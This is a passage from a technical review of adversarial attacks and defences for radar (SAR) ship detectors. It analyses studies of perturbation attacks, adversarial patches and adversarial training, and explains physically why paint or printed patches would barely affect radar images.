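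Timing is another obstacle. The attack computes its gradient on the finished image, including its speckle. Nobody knows that speckle before the satellite passes, because the ripples that will cause it have not formed yet. A universal perturbation, which works on many images, would solve this problem but not the others.

The attacker therefore needs access to the data. Ruan and colleagues divide radar imaging into six stages: transmission, the target's response, the returning echo, signal processing, image formation and the finished image. Digital attacks alter only the finished image. A physical attack would have to act on the target's response or the echo, for example by changing how the target reflects the pulse or by transmitting a finely controlled signal.

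Gao and colleagues (2023) locate the threat in satellite communications, which they consider vulnerable despite their technical sophistication. If the satellite sends raw echoes to the ground, an attack on the data link is harder than their experiment, because the echo of a single point is still spread over many pulses. The attacker would have to work out which changes to the raw signal would produce the desired pixels, and make them before the ground station forms the image. The experiment edits the finished image directly. The paper also discusses tampering with training data, but that requires access to a different file at a different time, and the scores above come from changes to the detector's input.

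Someone who can alter the finished image has cruder options, such as pasting sea over the ship or deleting the ship from the list of detections. A faint perturbation leaves fewer traces of tampering, but anyone who looks at that part of the image can still see the ship. The perturbation is therefore most useful where people look only at the detections, as they tend to when searching a large, mostly empty scene. A digital signature would expose even a one-pixel change if the operator signed the file before the attacker reached it and checked the signature just before detection.

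### Retraining the detector

To defend the detector, Gao's team added attacked images to the training data and retrained on the mixture. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images with their correct labels. The team also tested the retrained detectors on unaltered images held out from training, where the mAP had been 79.02% before retraining.

| Attack used for retraining | mAP on attacked images, before | mAP on attacked images, after | mAP on held-out clean images, after |
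|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 19.21% | 95.94% | 79.03% |
| SI-NI | 16.12% | 96.42% | 79.23% |
| Noise-adaptive | 11.86% | 96.82% | 84.58% |

Whether the recovery on attacked images shows real resistance depends on when the team made those images. Let $\theta_0$ be the detector's original weights and $\theta_1$ its weights after retraining. A perturbation $\eta(\theta_0)$, computed on the original detector, gives the loss

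$$L\big(\theta_1, x + \eta(\theta_0), y\big).$$

A white-box attacker would instead compute a new perturbation on the retrained detector and reach a loss close to

$$\max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta_1, x + \eta, y),$$

which is at least as high if both perturbations respect the same limit. The paper describes no step in which the team attacked the retrained weights afresh. If it reused the old perturbations, the retrained detector had only learned to cope with patterns aimed at its predecessor.

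After retraining, the detector scored only about one point lower on attacked images than the original had on clean ones. This near-complete recovery makes reuse plausible, because genuine resistance usually comes with a larger loss of accuracy. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of efficient radar classifiers, notes that adversarial training often needs wider or deeper networks to balance accuracy and robustness well. It defines robustness as accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack with a stated limit on the perturbation. Gao's experiment has no stated limit, so its result would have been hard to compare with others even if the attack had been fresh.

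Nobody had attacked the held-out images, so the gain from 79.02% to 84.58% on them shows that the extra training made the detector better at finding ships in ordinary images. The baseline was much lower than 97.88% because the team trained on a smaller share of the data. The 2023 paper describes a split of 50% for training, 20% for testing and 30% held out, while the conference version describes 40%, 20% and 40%. Both report the same baseline of 79.02%, so one description of the split is probably wrong.

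The cause of the gain is also unclear. Retraining on the one-step attack improved the clean score by only 0.01 points, so merely adding perturbed images was not enough. The noise may have helped by making the training images more varied. Training a detector on the same amount of ordinary random noise would have tested this, but the team does not report doing so.

### Adversarial training for ordinary accuracy

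Li and colleagues aimed for this kind of improvement. Radar ship datasets are small, and a detector can learn their peculiarities instead of the general appearance of ships. Engineers usually respond with data augmentation, creating new training images by flipping, cropping or mixing existing ones. Li and colleagues create new images with adversarial perturbations.

Their training minimises the sum of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its worst perturbed version:

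$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\|\eta\| \le c} L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\Big].$$

The limit $c$ applies to the total change across all pixels, so a perturbation can be strong in one place if it is weak elsewhere.

Batch normalisation rescales the features inside the network using their average and spread over a group of training images. These values differ between clean and perturbed images, so if both kinds share one set, the perturbed images distort the values for the clean ones. Li and colleagues therefore keep two sets of values, one for each kind of image, and use only the clean set when the finished detector searches for ships.

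A second change is that the method uses either the classification loss (the penalty for a wrong class) or the localisation loss (the penalty for a wrong position), whichever is larger. This trains the detector against both kinds of error, including boxes that drift off their ships, as in Gao's examples.

Each training round takes $K$ steps of gradient ascent on the image, then updates the weights once. Each step takes one pass through the network, which gives the gradients with respect to both the image and the weights. The method uses the image gradient to improve the perturbation and averages the $K$ weight gradients for the update. The paper gives no values for $K$ or $c$.

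The team tested the method on three datasets with four detectors: Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, YOLOv3 and CenterNet. The table shows the average precision over the four detectors, with a required overlap of 0.5. "Built-in" means the simple augmentation that comes with each detector, such as resizing and flipping.

| Dataset | Built-in augmentation | Best of eight other methods | Adversarial training |
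|---|---|---|---|
| SSDD | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| SAR-Ship-Dataset | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| AIR-SARShip | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The abstract reports larger gains of 8%, 10% and 17%, but these compare the method with the average of the eight other augmentation methods, which did worse than the built-in ones on all three datasets. On SSDD, the gain over the best alternative is 0.02, and the highest single score, 0.97, came from RetinaNet with mixup, which blends pairs of images. Much of the large gain on AIR-SARShip comes from YOLOv3, which improved from 0.46 to 0.73. The authors think their method suits this dataset because its images are larger and contain few ships. But an image 3,000 pixels wide at a resolution of 3 m covers only about 9 km, roughly the width of one tile in the Sentinel-1 scene.

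Li and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. On SSDD, plain adversarial training scored 0.88, slightly below the built-in augmentation. Separate normalisation raised this to 0.89, the choice between losses to 0.91 and the averaged gradients to 0.93. Adversarial training therefore beat the built-in augmentation on SSDD only with these refinements, but on the other two datasets it did so without them.

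All these scores come from clean images, and the paper reports no test under attack. Better accuracy on clean images does not imply better resistance to attack, which depends on how far a small change to the image can move the detector's score. Suppose a detector reports a ship whenever its score is above zero. Detector A gives a certain ship a score of 1, and the strongest allowed perturbation lowers it to 0.5. Detector B gives the same ship a score of 2, which leaves more room for ordinary variation in how ships look, but its weights make it more sensitive, and the same perturbation lowers its score to −1. The attack therefore hides the ship from B but not from A.

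Separate normalisation makes it especially unsafe to assume that the detector resists attacks. During training, the network uses one set of normalisation values for clean images and another for perturbed ones. In use, it applies the clean set to every image, including any that an attacker has altered, although it was never trained on perturbed images with that set. The operator could switch sets for attacked images only after identifying them. Some resistance may still carry over because the two configurations share all their other weights, but only an attack on the finished detector could measure it.

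Gao's figures also show that robustness to attack and accuracy on clean images can change separately. Retraining on the one-step attack raised the score on attacked images by 77 points but barely raised the score on held-out clean images. *RAID* (2025) found a similar separation in an unrelated task, recognising AI-generated pictures. It retrained four recognisers, and most improved on unaltered pictures, but high performance on those pictures did not imply greater robustness to attack.

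### Newer tests

Radar classifiers have since been put through harder tests than Gao's detector. *SRAW-Attack* tried three defences on a ResNet classifier of MSTAR target chips, using an attack that warps the image instead of adding noise to it. Adversarial training worked best, but the attack still succeeded in 62.95% of cases. It succeeded in 78.60% against JPEG compression and 79.65% against randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and combines the answers.

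This result comes from classifiers facing a type of perturbation that was absent from their training, so it does not give a failure rate for ship detectors. It does show why tests should include attacks that the defenders did not train against. In Gao's retraining results, each detector was tested against the same attack it was retrained on, which is the most favourable test for the defence.

Resistance to natural disturbances is a poor substitute for such a test. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026) presents a method for detectors that combine radar and optical images. The method reduces the weight of whichever image has become less useful. Under simulated speckle, it raised mAP50 from 74.8% to 80.6% on one dataset and from 87.2% to 93.6% on another. However, speckle is not designed to exploit the detector's weaknesses. In Gao's experiment,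 a detector lost about 4 points to random noise but 86 to the noise-adaptive attack. The method also calculates the weights from overall statistics of each image. A faint perturbation with a mean of zero would barely change these statistics, so an attacked radar image might keep its weight.

Even so, a second, optical image could make an attack harder, because the attacker may have to alter both files or overcome what the optical image shows. On a cloudy night the optical image offers little help, so the detector again depends on the radar.

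In a more recent attack on ship detectors, Zhang and colleagues optimised an adversarial patch on a medium-sized YOLOv5 model, then applied it to larger YOLOv5 models and three sizes of the newer YOLOv11. The patch's size and position follow the ship's true bounding box, so the attacker no longer has to control the surrounding sea.

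## Perturbing only the ship: the RaLP attack and the role of clutter

Two years before that patch, Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Region-Adaptive Local Perturbation-Based Method for Generating Adversarial Examples*, had already moved the perturbation from the whole image onto the ship. Their attack, RaLP (region-adaptive local perturbation), lowered the accuracy of a YOLOv3 detector by about 30% on each of three datasets. They perturbed only the ship because speckle changes from one image to the next and covers the background irregularly, which in their view greatly weakens perturbations that cover the whole image.

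RaLP handles speckle by filtering the finished image, so the attacker needs that image first. Its results are therefore weak evidence that the same pattern would still work the next time a satellite passes over the ship.

### Filtering, placing and resizing

RaLP's first module, the local perturbation generator, filters the image to reduce its speckle. Without this step, the perturbation would pick up features of the speckle in that particular image. The module then superimposes the perturbation on parts of the ship where speckle is weak. In the notation used earlier for patches, this amounts to

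$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \delta \odot M,$$

where the mask $M$ selects those parts. The ship's own pixels still contribute to the result, whereas an ordinary patch replaces them.

Filtering removes only some of the speckle. A simple filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. In the Sentinel-1 product described earlier, this reduces the spread of the speckle by about 30%, because the block covers 900 square metres and a resolution cell covers 440, so the block holds only about two independent values. If all nine values were independent, the filter would cut the spread to a third. A larger block would remove more speckle but would also blur a 100 m ship, which is only ten pixels long.

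The second module, the adaptive perturbation optimizer, fits the perturbation to the size and shape of the ship. Ships vary widely in size. In the dataset presented in *AIR-SARShip-1.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), about 6% of ships have bounding boxes smaller than 1,000 pixels, while most boxes measure 2,000 to 5,000 pixels. A fixed square of 30 by 30 pixels would cover only 18% of a 5,000-pixel box. On a ship with a box of 20 by 50 pixels, the same square would stick out over the water.

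In the linear model described earlier, with equal weights everywhere, a perturbation confined to the ship must be stronger per pixel to shift the output as far as one that covers the whole crop. The average ship in SAR-Ship-Dataset fills 1.73% of the crop, so the perturbation would have to be 58 times as strong. Real detectors probably give the ship's pixels more weight than the sea's, which would reduce this factor.

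Local perturbations are not always more effective than whole-image ones. Ruan and colleagues tested both on ten classifiers, using images of seven vehicle types. A universal whole-image perturbation succeeded in 46% of cases on average, and a patch in 24%. The patch did better on only three of the ten networks. These results depend on how strong each perturbation was allowed to be, so they do not refute Duan's argument about speckle, but they show that it needs to be tested with perturbations of matched strength.

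### What a fall of 30% means

Duan and colleagues tested RaLP on three datasets of very different sizes. The image and ship counts come from a comparison in *SAR-AIRcraft-1.0*, a paper on an aircraft dataset.

| Dataset | Images | Ships | Image size in pixels | Fall in YOLOv3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDD | 1,160 | 2,456 | 190 to 668 wide | 29.0% |
| SAR-Ship-Dataset | 43,819 | 59,535 | 256 × 256 | 29.9% |
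| AIR-SARShip | 31 | 461 | about 3,000 × 3,000 | 32.3% |

The abstract does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, and it gives no accuracy without an attack. The two readings give almost the same result for a detector that starts near 100%. Gao's detector scored 97.88% on clean SSDD images, and a fall of 29.0% from there would leave 68.9% if measured in percentage points, or 69.5% if measured as a share.

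For AIR-SARShip the difference could be large. Li and colleagues measured an average precision of 46% on that dataset for YOLOv3 with its built-in augmentation. From that baseline, a fall of 32.3 points would leave 14%, while a fall of 32.3% of its value would leave 31%. RaLP would be far more damaging on AIR-SARShip than on SSDD under the first reading, and about equally damaging on both under the second.

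Nor do the figures show how many ships the attack hid, because false or badly placed boxes could account for some of the loss.

RaLP's effect looks modest beside that of the whole-image attack on SSDD, but the two attacks changed very different numbers of pixels.

Duan and colleagues also report verifying that the attack transfers between models and between datasets, though the abstract gives no scores for either. Those scores matter because Kim, Han and colleagues, in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, warn that an attack focused only on the target can overfit the substitute network on which the attacker computes it, and then work poorly on the real victim. Their warning concerns classifiers, but it gives some reason to doubt that leaving out the background makes an attack more general.

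A convincing transfer test would compare RaLP with random noise of the same strength in the same place. If a second detector scored 90% on clean images, 80% with the noise and 75% under RaLP, only 5 of the 15 points lost would be due to the design of the pattern.

Differences in resolution could also affect transfer between datasets. Sun and colleagues give a resolution of 3 to 20 m for the older crop datasets, whereas AIR-SARShip has 1 m and 3 m images. A pattern that spans a ship's bow in one dataset could span the whole ship in another, unless the second module resizes it. SAR-Ship-Dataset and AIR-SARShip also both contain images from China's Gaofen-3 satellite, so successful transfer between them would be weaker evidence than successful transfer between different satellites.

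### Why new speckle can spoil a pattern

On a single finished image, speckle is no obstacle to a white-box attacker, because the gradient already takes it into account. The difficulty begins when the attacker reuses the pattern. Let $x$ be the image on which the attacker computed it, $x'$ a second image of the same ship with new speckle, and $g$ the gradient of the detection loss $L$. For a small perturbation $\eta$ of the gradient-sign kind, the loss on the second image is roughly

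$$L(x' + \eta) \approx L(x') + \epsilon \sum_i g_i(x')\,\mathrm{sign}\big(g_i(x)\big).$$

The change to a pixel raises the loss if the pixel's gradient has the same sign in both images, and lowers it otherwise. If all gradients are the same size and the signs agree at a fraction $p$ of the pixels, the pattern keeps $2p - 1$ of its effect, which is half at $p = 0.75$ and nothing at $p = 0.5$.

If the detector were perfectly linear, its gradient would be the same for every image, and the pattern would lose none of its effect under new speckle. How much new speckle weakens the pattern therefore depends on how nonlinear the network is, which only an experiment can establish. New speckle also changes $L(x')$ itself, so a ship that the detector barely found in the first image may be easy to detect in the second.

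Filtering should make the pattern depend less on one speckle sample. Another approach is to compute the pattern from many samples. *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM* does this by varying the speckle randomly, and reports black-box success rates 3% to 55% higher than existing attacks on MSTAR and 6% to 57.5% higher on FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images. The method also changes the search for the gradient direction in two other ways, so the speckle changes may account for only part of the gain. Ruan and colleagues list a related "speckle variant attack", which also restricts the perturbation to the target.

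Placing the pattern where speckle is weak makes physical sense too. Speckle is strongest, relative to the average brightness, where many small reflectors of similar strength share a resolution cell. On a ship, one large plate or corner can dominate a cell. If that reflector is $r$ times as strong as the average echo from everything else in the cell, the spread of the pixel's intensity relative to its mean is

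$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + 2r}}{1 + r}$$

in an image from a single measurement. This is 100% for $r = 0$, which is pure speckle, and 14% for $r = 100$. A dominated cell therefore looks much the same under new speckle, as long as the ship keeps the same angle to the radar. It is also very bright. An attacker who edits pixels can darken it at no cost, but a device on the ship would have to counter a very strong echo.

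### Calm water, rough water and harbours

Clutter affects a local attack differently in different waters. On a calm sea, the ship is hard to hide because it stands out against an almost black background. But only the ship changes much between images, so a pattern that works has a fair chance of working again.

On a rough sea the background is brighter, and its speckle grows in proportion. If the average brightness of the water in a four-look image rises from 10 to 40 grey levels, the spread of the speckle rises from 5 to 20. A change of 16 levels at the edge of the ship is about three times the spread on calm water but smaller than the spread on rough water. Even before an attack, the detector is less certain of a ship on rough water, so a weaker perturbation may hide it in one image, though the next image may need a different one.

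Waves add a second kind of variation, because some patches of sea are brighter than others on average. Radar engineers often describe the combination with a K distribution, which multiplies speckle by a randomly varying local brightness. If a shape parameter $\nu$ sets how uneven the sea is, with lower values for rougher patterns, the intensity varies relative to its mean by

$$\sqrt{\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\nu}\Big)\Big(1 + \frac{1}{L}\Big) - 1}$$

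after averaging $L$ looks. With four looks this is 50% for a uniform sea and 94% for $\nu = 2$. Taking more looks reduces the speckle but leaves the patches, and a small smoothing filter like the one above would leave them too.

Quays and cranes in a harbour stay in place and return strong echoes on every pass. These echoes can merge with the echo of a moored ship, which makes it hard to tell where a perturbation fitted to the ship should end. But an attacker who knows the harbour can prepare for much of this clutter if the satellite returns on the same track. The track matters because the same place looks different from another direction, as Sun and colleagues show with a pair of images. Similar fixed clutter surrounds vehicles on land.

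AIR-SARShip contains all three settings, though very unevenly. Its 31 images come from Gaofen-3, and Sun and colleagues list a sea state for each. Added up, their list gives the following totals:

| Sea state | Images near shore | Ships near shore | Images offshore | Ships offshore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 | 242 | 2 | 54 |
| 2 | 7 | 80 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 34 |

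Almost two thirds of the 461 ships are in calm water, and three calm images contain 207 of them. Only 34 ships are in the roughest water, level 4, and all of them are offshore. If the levels follow the standard scale from 0 to 9, level 4 is a moderate sea with waves of 1.25 to 2.5 m, so the dataset has no storms. Sun and colleagues test on ten images, and ten drawn at random would include one or two at level 4. SSDD and SAR-Ship-Dataset do not make up for the lack of rough water near the coast, as Sun and colleagues describe the backgrounds in both datasets as mostly offshore.

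RaLP's figure of 32.3% for AIR-SARShip is an average over all these conditions, which can hide large differences between them. In the dataset paper, the best network reached an average precision of 96.3% offshore but 68.1% near shore, and a simpler one, SSD-512, fell from 89.4% to 40.3%. If RaLP worked mainly near shore, it mostly hid ships that a detector was already likely to miss. If it worked equally well offshore, it would be more worrying for surveillance of open water.

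The dataset is only a small step towards whole scenes. Sun and colleagues cut its images into tiles of 500 by 500 pixels before detection, and a typical ship fills 0.8% to 2% of a tile. That is close to the share in the SAR-Ship-Dataset crops and far above the share in the tiles of the Sentinel-1 scene.

### The next satellite pass

Ruan and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with the RaLP paper, class RaLP as a digital attack. The filter requires the image's actual speckle, and placing the perturbation requires the ship's position and shape in that image. An attacker at sea would have none of this information when the radar pulse arrives.

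A pattern of pixels also does not correspond to a pattern on deck. *A physics-orientd method for attacking SAR images using salient regions* points out that radar imaging does not follow a "what you see is what you get" principle, because the picture depends on the imaging equations. Suppose the ship's echo in one cell has amplitude $a$ and a device adds an echo of amplitude $b$ that differs in phase by $\varphi$. The pixel's intensity becomes

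$$a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\varphi.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the intensity can be anything from 0.25 to 2.25 times the original, so the same device could darken the pixel on one pass and brighten it on the next. If the device is 10 m to the side of the main reflector, as seen from a radar with a 5 cm wavelength, turning the ship by about 0.07 degrees can switch the intensity from one extreme to the other.

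Some attacks on classifiers take part of this physics into account when searching for a perturbation. According to Ruan, *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* generates artificial reflectors and optimises their positions and responses instead of setting pixels freely. *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* places such reflectors only on the target, limits their strength to what a radar system can record, and checks the result by simulating the echoes. Its average success rate over ten classifiers was 35.81%.

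A first test of RaLP could be done entirely in software. The attacker would compute the pattern on one image of a ship, then add it to an image of the same ship from a later pass, keeping the pattern's shape, strength and position relative to the hull unchanged. If the attacker instead filtered the second image and chose a new position, the test would again measure only how well RaLP edits an existing image.

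## Patches against ships in optical images, and how large they would be in a radar scene

An optical camera records the colours on a surface, so an attacker can print a patch and lay it on a ship's deck. Most patch research therefore uses optical images. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested a patch on overhead images of ships, and three detectors missed more than half of the ships. The design would not work in a Sentinel-1 scene, because a patch of the same relative size on a 100 m ship would be smaller than one resolution cell.

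### A patch trained on altered ships

The experiments use HRSC2016, a public dataset of 1,061 high-resolution images of ports and open sea, containing 2,976 ships. The team resized the images to 640 by 640 pixels and trained three versions of the YOLOv5 detector on them, N, S and M, in increasing order of size. The patch starts as a 64-pixel square, and the method rescales it to fit each ship, with a size ratio of 0.12. The paper does not specify whether this ratio refers to width or area. On a ship with a square bounding box, the patch would cover 1.4% of the box if the ratio refers to width and 12% if it refers to area.

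Each training round has three stages. The method first cuts out every ship, alters it at random by darkening, brightening, blurring or adding simulated rain, and puts it back into the otherwise unchanged image. It then matches the patch's contrast, brightness and noise to the scene, and rotates and scales the patch to fit the ship. Finally, it adjusts the patch to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties,

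$$L = \alpha L_{\mathrm{det}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{tv}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{nps}}.$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the highest confidence of any box in the image, $L_{\mathrm{tv}}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $L_{\mathrm{nps}}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

Any patch hides part of the ship, so the team also tested patches of random noise:

| Detector | AP, noise patch | AP, trained patch | Recall, noise patch | Recall, trained patch |
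|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M | 92.7% | 38.5% | 93.3% | 42.7% |
| YOLOv5-S | 88.3% | 38.5% | 89.7% | 43.7% |
| YOLOv5-N | 88.8% | 30.9% | 89.9% | 35.7% |

The trained pattern thus lowers recall by 46 to 54 points more than covering alone does. Few of the radar experiments described so far include such a control. For clean images, the paper's table lists an average precision of 99.0% for all three detectors, but its text gives 94.8% to 96.9%, possibly because the table scores the attack against each detector's own output on clean images.

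### False detections from an altered background

Many attackers alter the whole image while training a patch, hoping the patch will work under varied conditions and on other detectors. Liu and colleagues object that this can make the detector report ships in the altered background. These false detections enter the loss and disturb the training, even though the patch did not cause them.

The form of $L_{\mathrm{det}}$ makes this plausible. Suppose the detector gives the patched ship a confidence of 0.6, and brightening the whole image makes it report a quay as a ship with a confidence of 0.8. The loss is then 0.8, and its gradient only adjusts the patch to lower the quay's score. The patch has little influence on the quay, and the training step does not make it any better at hiding the ship.

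The team compared success rates for patches trained with no alterations, with alterations to the whole image, and with alterations to the ships alone:

| Detector | No alterations | Whole image | Ships only |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M | 42.0% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| YOLOv5-S | 48.2% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| YOLOv5-N | 58.8% | 56.3% | 58.0% |

Altering only the ships worked better than altering the whole image on all three detectors. It was clearly better than altering nothing only on YOLOv5-M. If the 444 test images contain a proportional share of the ships, they have about 1,250, and the sampling error of a rate near 50% is about 1.4 points. The differences of about one point on the other two detectors could therefore be chance.

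These results do not show that false detections were the cause, because the comparison does not include a count of them. The method also alters each ship in an image differently, and this greater variety could explain some of the gain.

Patches trained on one detector worked less well on the others. The patch trained on YOLOv5-M succeeded in 54.1% of cases on that detector and 38.3% on YOLOv5-S. On YOLOv5-N, the table gives 49.9%, but the gain reported in the text works out to 39.7%.

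Changing the brightness of a whole radar crop could also cause false detections by pushing harbour buildings or islands over the detection threshold. An experimenter who alters the background should therefore apply the same alterations without a patch and count the false ships.

### Patch size in earlier aerial work

Liu and colleagues consider their success rates low compared with those on everyday photographs. They suggest this is because a patch small relative to the ship does not cover the features the detector uses to recognise the ship. They kept the size ratio at 0.12 throughout, so their results do not test this explanation.

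An earlier paper, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), tested patches of different sizes on aircraft in satellite and aerial images, using a YOLOv2 detector. A patch with a fifth of the bounding box's width and height, or 4% of its area, reduced the average precision to 5.6%. A patch with a tenth of the width and height reduced it to 37.8%. With noise patches of the same sizes, the average precision was 52.3% and 94.0% respectively. The smaller patch was weaker overall, but its pattern contributed more, because much of the larger patch's effect came from covering the aircraft. When the larger patch was beside the aircraft instead of on it, the average precision was still 83.3%.

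A year later, Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, scaled one patch to fit each aircraft. In their formula, the patch's final size depends only on the aircraft, so starting with more pixels adds detail without covering more of the target. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels lowered the average precision from 93.1% to 62.3%, and a 30 by 30 patch lowered it to 44.9%. More detail than that did not help, and the average precision with a 50 by 50 patch was 49.0%.

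Other studies scale their patches differently. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) keeps a fixed ratio between the areas of the patch and the object. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides each object's bounding box into a grid that can vary with the box's size, and perturbs only the grid squares whose removal affects the detector most. Scale is still a research problem, and *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (2026) optimises a single patch to stay effective as the object's size changes continuously.

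Outdoor tests show how much scale matters. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which a drone filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, with printed patches on its roof and beside its route. The patches had worked digitally, but the team found no frame in which the printed ones worked as intended. One digital patch was 160 pixels wide, which at 0.3 m per pixel is 48 m on the ground and an area of 2,304 square metres, whereas the largest prints were about 1.2 m wide. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

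Printed patches can fool detectors from the air. *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* rescales the patch during training according to the drone's height. Against YOLOv3, the patches succeeded about six times as often from 45 to 60 m as from 105 to 120 m. Against YOLOv5, they almost never worked from the higher range.

### From pixels to metres

By the same conversion, some radar patches would be very large on the ground. Zhang and colleagues compared their 2026 attack with two optical methods whose patches of 120 by 120 pixels lowered the mAP50 by less than 8 points. Such a patch covers 22% of a crop of 256 by 256 pixels and has nearly 13 times the area of the average ship's box. It would be 1.2 km wide if the pixels are 10 m apart, 360 m at 3 m and 120 m at 1 m. A third method's patch covered 15% of the crop. If square, it would be about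 99 pixels wide, or nearly 1 km at 10 m.

The crops come from images with different resolutions. According to *A SAR Dataset of Ship Detection for Deep Learning under Complex Backgrounds* (2019), which introduced SAR-Ship-Dataset, the Gaofen-3 images have resolutions of 3, 5, 8 and 10 m, and the rest come from several Sentinel-1 modes. A patch that is a fixed number of pixels wide therefore corresponds to objects of very different sizes on the ground. Scaling the patch to the ship's bounding box avoids this problem, as long as the box has enough pixels to hold a pattern.

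A small crop also makes the patch a large part of the network's input. The 120-pixel patch covers 22% of the crop but would cover only 2.25% of one of the 800-pixel tiles from the Sentinel-1 scene. Results from the crop are therefore weak evidence of how far the patch could disturb detections elsewhere in the tile.

### Few cells, few patterns

Converting pixels to metres still overstates how much detail a radar can record. The number of roughly independent values on an object is its area $A$ divided by the area of a resolution cell,

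$$N \approx \frac{A}{\rho_r\,\rho_a},$$

where $\rho_r$ and $\rho_a$ are the resolutions across and along the flight direction. A ship of 100 by 20 m covers 2,000 square metres, or five cells at a resolution of 20 m. A vehicle of 7 by 3.5 m is far smaller, but at a resolution of 0.3 m it covers about 270. These counts are approximate because a strong echo spills into neighbouring cells.

If each cell could only be bright or dark, the ship would have 32 possible patterns, and the number for the vehicle would have about 80 digits. In the linear model from the start, a designed pattern shifts the detector's output $\sqrt{N}$ times as far as random changes of the same strength. This factor is 2.2 for the ship, 16 for the vehicle, and 120 for a digital patch of 120 by 120 freely chosen pixels. Even the coarsest patch that Lu and colleagues tested had 100 elements, twenty times the number of cells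 in the ship.

The patch from HRSC2016 would do even worse. If the ratio of 0.12 refers to area, the patch would cover 240 square metres of this ship, less than the 440 covered by one cell of the usual Sentinel-1 product. The radar would merge the whole patch and the deck around it into one or a few values.

Finer pixel spacing does not reveal detail smaller than the radar's resolution. Suppose an attacker adds alternating bright and dark stripes, each 10 m wide, to a digital image. A radar with a resolution of 20 m could not separate real stripes of that width and would show them as a nearly even grey. Resampling the radar image to 2.5 m pixels would add more grey pixels but would not recover the stripes.

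The table applies these conversions to the 100 m ship, using the resolutions and pixel spacings that ESA lists for three Sentinel-1 products. The last row is the wide-swath product after resampling.

| Product | Pixel spacing | Resolution | Pixels on ship | Cells on ship | Width of 120-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripmap, full resolution | 3.5 m | 9 × 9 m | 163 | 25 | 420 m |
| Wide swath | 10 m | 20 × 22 m | 20 | 4.5 | 1.2 km |
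| Extra-wide swath | 25 m | 50 × 50 m | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3 km |
| Wide swath, resampled | 2.5 m | 20 × 22 m | 320 | 4.5 | 300 m |

Only better resolution puts more cells on the ship, and it can bring more speckle. According to ESA, the wide-swath data have a resolution of about 3 m along the beam and 22 m along the flight direction before averaging. At a beam angle of 38 degrees, 3 m along the beam is about 5 m on the ground, so the ship would cover about 18 cells. Each cell would have the full speckle of a single look, making a faint pattern harder to reproduce on the next pass.

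An attacker could gain cells by extending the patch over the water. The 1.2 km-wide patch contains more than 3,000 cells, but the attacker would have to control the echo from 1.44 square kilometres of sea. Suppression does not always need a detailed pattern, because a ship of five cells also gives the detector little to recognise. An attacker who could dim all five might hide the ship without any pattern.

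### Why paint does not work

Pigments decide which wavelengths of visible light a surface reflects, but they have almost no effect on a radar pulse with a wavelength of about 5 cm. A coat of ordinary paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick, and the steel beneath it reflects the pulse. The paint also does not make the surface rough enough to matter, because by the rule given earlier, a surface counts as smooth at this wavelength if its relief is below about 1.6 mm. A black-and-white pattern painted on a steel deck would therefore be practically invisible to the radar. A printed sheet of paper would be too, because most of the pulse would pass through it.

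*SAR-PATT* (2024), a study of attacks on radar classifiers, also distinguishes between changing the pattern on a surface, which does not change the pixels, and changing its roughness or scattering coefficient (how strongly it scatters the pulse), which does. Unlike ordinary paint, radar-absorbing coatings can change the image, but through their electrical properties and thickness rather than their colour. Shape also matters, so unlike a poster, a corner reflector on deck could change the image.

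Some of the optical training method therefore cannot be used directly in radar. The penalty for unprintable colours would have to become a penalty for echoes that no available material or device could produce. The attacker also could not use colour, because the crops in SAR-Ship-Dataset are grey images with one brightness value per pixel. This may weaken the attack, since Adhikari and colleagues found that a less colourful patch on aircraft was much less effective than a colourful one of the same size.

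Rain and darkness are also poor substitutes for the variation that would affect a radar patch, which comes from speckle, the ship's heading and the angle of the beam. Even mirroring an image is questionable, because a flipped ship no longer has the distortions that the radar's viewing direction would produce. The SAR-Ship-Dataset detectors were trained without any such alterations for this reason.

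SAR-PATT tests its attack in a simulator instead of printing a patch. It first computes a perturbation of the simulated echoes, then traces the affected echoes back to small triangles on a three-dimensional model of a car, jeep or van and changes their reflective properties. A ray-tracing program then produces a new radar image. The paper calls this a physical attack, but nobody built the altered surfaces. It reports average fooling rates of up to 97.87% across six classifiers, which did not have to find the vehicles in a larger scene.

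## A patch that dims the ship: the 2026 attenuation attack

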